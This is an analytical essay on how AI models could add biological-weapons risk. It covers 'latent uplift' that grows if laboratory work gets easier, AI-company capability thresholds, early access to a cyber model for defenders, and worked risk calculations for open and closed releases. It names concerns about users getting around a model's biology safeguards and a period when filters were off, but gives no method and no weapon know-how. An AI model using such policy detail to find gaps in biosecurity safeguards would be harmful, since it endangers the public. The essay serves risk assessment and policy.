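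AI can also speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, but design may not be the slow part. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but people outside trials did not get a Covid-19 vaccine from Western companies until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time. Broad-spectrum antivirals could help before a new vaccine is ready if companies have already developed them and governments have stockpiled them.

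Preparedness might prevent some attacks too. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND treats it as a form of deterrence, because an attack is less attractive if it is likely to fail. This should deter people with a specific goal more than someone who mainly wants to cause panic.

Later stages of an attack may also remain hard, whatever defenders do. Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but could have killed hundreds if it had released the sarin as planned. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of such attacks less well than the laboratory side. The later stages could therefore become easier without anyone noticing.

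| Defence | Does the technology that lowers the barrier also help the defence? | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Partly, but it may also produce designs that are harder to recognise | 17 years from the first comprehensive US guidance to the full 2026 policy |
| Checks by laboratory operators | Yes, because software can review requests | Could start when a laboratory opens |
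| Outbreak detection | Yes, through better sequencing and analysis | Years to build a network |
| New vaccines and treatments | Yes for design, less for testing and manufacturing | About a year for the first Covid-19 vaccines |
| Protective masks and cleaner indoor air | Very little | Years to stockpile and install |
| Difficulty of delivery | No, and AI might reduce it | Already present, but may not last |

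Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework for advanced AI, says that the most important investments in resilience take years and that nobody can make them during a crisis. In the example at the start of this section, a tenfold rise in capable actors added 0.045 attacks a year. If governments waited for that rise before starting on defences that took eight years to build, they could expect 0.36 extra attacks in the meantime, compared with almost none if they had started eight years earlier.

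Defences can also get worse. According to Transformer, the US government laid off nearly a quarter of its health department's staff in 2025, which reduced its capacity to trace diseases and to develop and distribute vaccines.

### What happened when defenders got Claude Mythos first?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. The company wanted defenders to be able to fix important software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

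Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, often volunteers, who had patched 75. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The low number is partly because many of the reports were recent. But the bottleneck in defence had moved from finding flaws to repairing them, and AI that was better at finding flaws did little for maintainers who were already overloaded.

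It is unclear how many attacks the head start prevented. Anthropic's September report found no cyberattacks that used Mythos, but attackers were doing serious damage with weaker models that anyone could use.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls the early access an "ad hoc success", because it depended on one company's decision to act responsibly. But when a related model, Fable, came out two months later, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable worldwide, and restored it after the department lifted the restrictions.

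SecureBio expects a similar moment in biology to be harder to handle, for three reasons. Cyber security experts had a fairly clear idea of which abilities would be dangerous, whereas models' help with biology is more likely to increase gradually, with no obvious point at which it becomes dangerous. Biological risk is also harder to observe and measure, because harm depends on physical work as well as the model. Biological agents can also reproduce and spread, which favours the attacker and can turn a small release into a very large one.

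SecureBio's comparison leaves out that the need for physical work also gives defenders more time to respond. A hacker can use a new model's abilities immediately, but a would-be biological attacker still needs a laboratory and time to practise. Defenders have the most extra time now, while production is hard, and they would lose much of it if production became easier for all attackers.

SecureBio wants the US government to prepare by supporting independent tests of AI models and by keeping advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. It develops such tests, so it has an interest in the first proposal, but the Fable episode suggests that officials had no established process to follow.

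Early access to a biology model would also help defenders less than early access to Mythos did. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers as soon as it is ready. A biologist who used a new model to find a weakness in people's immunity would still have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. The two months between the releases of Mythos and Fable would not be nearly long enough for that.

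## How should a risk assessment count uplift that has little effect yet?

An assessor can estimate how much risk a model adds today, or how much it would add if production became easier while people could still use the model. In the calculation based on Righetti's model, planning help raised the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 0.08 percentage points while laboratory work was hard, and by 0.70 points once that work had become easier. The smaller figure is the present risk from such help, and the larger one is its conditional risk, since laboratory work may never become easier.

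An assessment that reports only present risk leaves out the overhang, but reporting only the risk that would exist without the production barrier treats that barrier as already gone. Combining the two requires an estimate of how likely the barrier is to fall during the model's lifetime, which has no fixed end if the model's weights are open.

### What do the companies' thresholds measure?

AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they plan stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and deploy it. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to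 developing new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

Both thresholds mainly concern present risk. CB-1 is about help that leads to a usable weapon, so a model that greatly improved people's plans but left them unable to do the laboratory work would arguably not cross it. CB-2 refers to the current barrier, so if automated laboratories later removed a different obstacle, existing models could become more dangerous without getting closer to the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, Mowshowitz calls scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that route.

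For CB-2, Anthropic suggests comparing a new model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline like this makes gradual progress harder to miss. If each of ten successive models were 20% more helpful than the last, no single release would look important, but the tenth would be about six times as helpful as the starting point. However, Anthropic fixes the baseline only for AI and takes laboratory technology as it is at the time of the assessment.

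Anterola and colleagues quote hacking thresholds from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that differ in whether they leave room for future risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its "High" level at a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Help that leaves the bottleneck in place doesn't count, so this wording covers only present risk. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm could include the chance that a barrier falls later, but the wording gives no time period, so an assessor could also leave that chance out. Hacking has no laboratory stage, so neither threshold shows how the company would treat latent biological uplift.

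| Threshold | What the model must do | Compared with | Risk covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic training make and deploy a known weapon | Not stated | Mostly present |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts needed for a new weapon | The best AI models of 2023 | Mostly present |
| OpenAI, High (hacking) | Remove existing bottlenecks | Not stated | Present |
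| Google DeepMind (hacking) | Add expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | Present or conditional, depending on the period |

Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, including plans for monitoring risks over time. The policy doesn't require an estimate of how much uplift today's models would provide if laboratory work became easier.

### Anthropic's judgements in autumn 2026

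Anthropic judged three models in a row to be above CB-1 and below CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes this judgement as somewhat uncertain. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same result, because that model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

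Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which people used the model on difficult research problems. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without it they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often overestimated how new an idea was and misjudged which technical details mattered.

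The time saved nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, which is consistent with latent uplift. But the obstacle here seems to be scientific judgement, so a better AI model or one good scientist on the team might remove it, while an automated laboratory might not.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but asks what result would have, and doubts that these tests would reveal a step change in advance. Latent uplift makes a step change harder to foresee, because the change could come from outside the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that Anthropic depends heavily on labor-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Slow tests are a particular problem if laboratory technology changes between one test and the next.

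The CB-1 judgements are more cautious than the threshold's wording might suggest. The only large laboratory trial, which used older models, found little or no effect on whether novices completed the work. Anthropic still treats its current models as able to help novices make known weapons, and applies safeguards accordingly, although nobody has shown that this uplift works from start to finish.

### Can the developer change its mind?

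Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, argues in a February 2026 post for METR that occasional large trials are enough only if a release can be reversed to some degree. If a trial of a closed model gives a worrying result, the developer can tighten its safeguards, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This reasoning fails if nobody can roll back the release, if too much could go wrong between trials, or if the next trial is too far away.

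An open-weight release is irreversible, so the assessment made beforehand has to cover every later year in which the model might be useful, including years when people can use laboratory services that don't exist yet. Anterola and colleagues partly allow for this by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model available to the public through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access and potentially higher for open weights. But a single factor doesn't distinguish between a model having more users today and having users for longer.

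Developers of closed models can adjust who has access and how strict the safeguards are. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

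A company may not tighten its safeguards in time, even if it can. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The users were contractors rather than the public, but a safeguard that Anthropic meant to have was missing for eleven months. Tightening safeguards also can't take back answers a model has already given.

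Righetti notes that recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to build. Companies should therefore develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and think in advance about which results would lead them to use those safeguards. A company worried about an overhang could likewise prepare stricter settings now and decide which new laboratory service or machine would lead it to switch them on.

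### A five-year example

Suppose a new model provides the planning help from the calculation based on Righetti's model, and nothing else offers the same help. The laboratory barrier has a 10% chance of falling at the start of each year and stays down once it has fallen. The chance that it falls within five years is then:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

On average, production is hard for about 3.7 of the five years and easy for about 1.3. If the model stays available throughout, the chance of an epidemic that it adds is:

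3.7 × 0.08 + 1.3 × 0.70 ≈ 1.2 percentage points

An assessor who considered only present risk would have put this at 0.4 points, and one who assumed the barrier had already fallen would have put it at 3.5.

The figure would be lower if the developer could recall the model or block this kind of help. The table assumes that tightened safeguards work perfectly and that the developer acts only after the barrier falls.

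| Release | Added chance of an epidemic over five years (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Closed model, safeguards tightened after one month | 0.32 |
| Closed model, after six months | 0.44 |
| Closed model, after one year | 0.58 |
| Closed model, after two years | 0.82 |
| Open-weight model | 1.2 |

A response within six months removes almost two-thirds of the risk, but one that takes two years removes only about a third. Weak safeguards have a similar effect to slow ones. If the tightened safeguards blocked only 80% of the help, the figure for a six-month response would be 0.59 instead of 0.44. The response time includes noticing that the barrier has fallen, which could take longer than changing the model. But new attackers would need time to practise, so the danger might not reach its full level at once.

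These figures also assume that no rival offers the same help. If another company publishes an equally capable open-weight model, neither kind of release adds anything from then on, because anyone it would have helped can use the rival's model.

| When an equal open-weight rival appears | Added by an open-weight release | Added by a closed release with a six-month response |
|---|---|---|
| Not within five years | 1.2 | 0.44 |
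| After two years | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| After one year | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Already available | 0 | 0 |

The middle rows are probably the most realistic, given how quickly open-weight models have been catching up. In those rows, the choice between open and closed release seems to matter much less. But the danger to the public barely changes from row to row, because the rival model supplies most of the risk that the new model no longer adds.

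### Is latent risk too speculative to count?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) argues that claims about AI and biological weapons need a precise threat model and a sound way to test it. A threat model is an account of who would use which AI system to do what, and how that would lead to harm. The review found that studies comparing AI with the internet had not established a statistically significant increase in risk. It concluded that the evidence did not support popular concerns, and called for analysis of the whole chain from idea to release. The team includes employees of the AI companies Cohere and Mistral. Later studies have found larger gains on planning tasks, but the demand for a precise threat model remains reasonable.

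Latent risk is clearly open to this criticism. Believers can explain a trial that finds no effect by saying that the uplift is latent, and years without an attack by saying that the barrier has not fallen yet. A claim that fits every possible result does not help an assessor judge the risk.

Assessors can partly avoid this by stating which barrier they assume and what would show that it had fallen. "Laboratory work gets easier" is too vague, but someone could check whether "a customer with no training can have a complete, harmless virology project carried out remotely for under $10,000" has come true. Assessors would give that event a yearly probability and set a date to review the forecast. A single forecast is still hard to refute, since a barrier with a 10% yearly chance of falling has a 59% chance of lasting five years. A set of forecasts is easier to check. If ten independent barriers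 each had a 10% yearly chance of falling, about four should fall within five years, and the chance that none did would be 0.5%.

The rest of the claim can be tested before the barrier falls. If the AI group did no better than the internet group in the trial with technicians proposed earlier, the model tested would have little latent uplift of this kind. The technicians would have to follow instructions without correcting them, because otherwise their own knowledge would hide differences between the plans. Testing the stages together would also answer a complaint by Peppin and colleagues, who knew of no experiment connecting access to information with the later steps of an attack.

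Leaving out the forecast about the barrier would also make the assessment only slightly less speculative. If the barrier's yearly chance of falling were 2% instead of 10%, the open-weight model in the example would add 0.58 points instead of 1.2. At 30% it would add 2.3, about four times as much as at 2%. Experts and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's model gave ranges covering about a factor of 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and that uncertainty affects estimates of present risk just as much.

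### Would the same argument restrict ordinary science?

Almost any biological knowledge could help an attacker if production became easy enough. Universities teach this knowledge and journals publish it, and it can't be withdrawn once published. Counting latent risk could therefore seem to justify restricting large parts of biology, and the argument itself sets no limit on how much to restrict.

A risk above zero isn't enough to justify a restriction. The risk must be large enough to outweigh the restriction's downsides. A new textbook that repeats older ones adds almost no risk, while a model that tailors its answers to millions of people may add much more. Restrictions can also be narrow, as with the virology and toxicology work that Fable 5 still blocks. But the right limits are hard to set. Anthropic's 85% cut implies that the original blocks stopped much work that the company was willing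 to allow.

The five-year example leaves out lost benefits, which matter as much as the size of the risk. Righetti's baseline of about 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic, implies roughly 1.3 million deaths per epidemic on average. The open-weight model would then cause about 10,000 more expected deaths over five years than a closed one with a six-month response. To offset this, an open release would have to save at least that many more lives than a closed one, perhaps by helping medical researchers who can't send patient data to an outside company. If an equal open-weight rival appeared after one year, the difference would shrink to fewer than 500 deaths, and the benefits could easily be larger.

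Benefits can be latent too. A model might suggest treatments faster than anyone can test them, and the automated laboratories that let attackers use its latent uplift would also speed up that testing. An assessor who counts harms that depend on easier production should count those benefits as well.

### Should a company count only the risk it adds?

Peppin and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that an AI system adds to that from tools people already have. A good argument for judging only this added risk is that refusing a question protects nobody if another model will answer it. OpenAI's framework takes marginal risk into account, according to Anterola and colleagues, so its assessment of a model depends partly on how other companies behave.

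The problem with this argument is that every company can use it. Suppose five companies are each about to publish an equally capable open-weight model in the same month. Each can correctly say that holding back its model would change nothing, because the other four would still be available. Yet the five models together would add the full 1.2 points in the example. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection.

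Anthropic's policy is a compromise. The company says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small because of its rivals. If it decides to proceed largely because of a marginal-risk argument, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company also commits to a minimum level of protection against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. But Anthropic does not promise to follow its more ambitious industry-wide recommendations alone.

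Marginal risk also depends on when an assessor measures it. Suppose several closed models already give the same planning help as a new open-weight one, so the new model's marginal risk today is zero. If the production barrier then fell and the other developers all tightened their safeguards within six months, the open-weight model would be the only remaining source of that help. On the assumptions of the five-year example, its release would add about 0.78 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic. An assessor should therefore compare a new model with the alternatives that will still be available after production becomes easier, which may be fewer than on the day of release.
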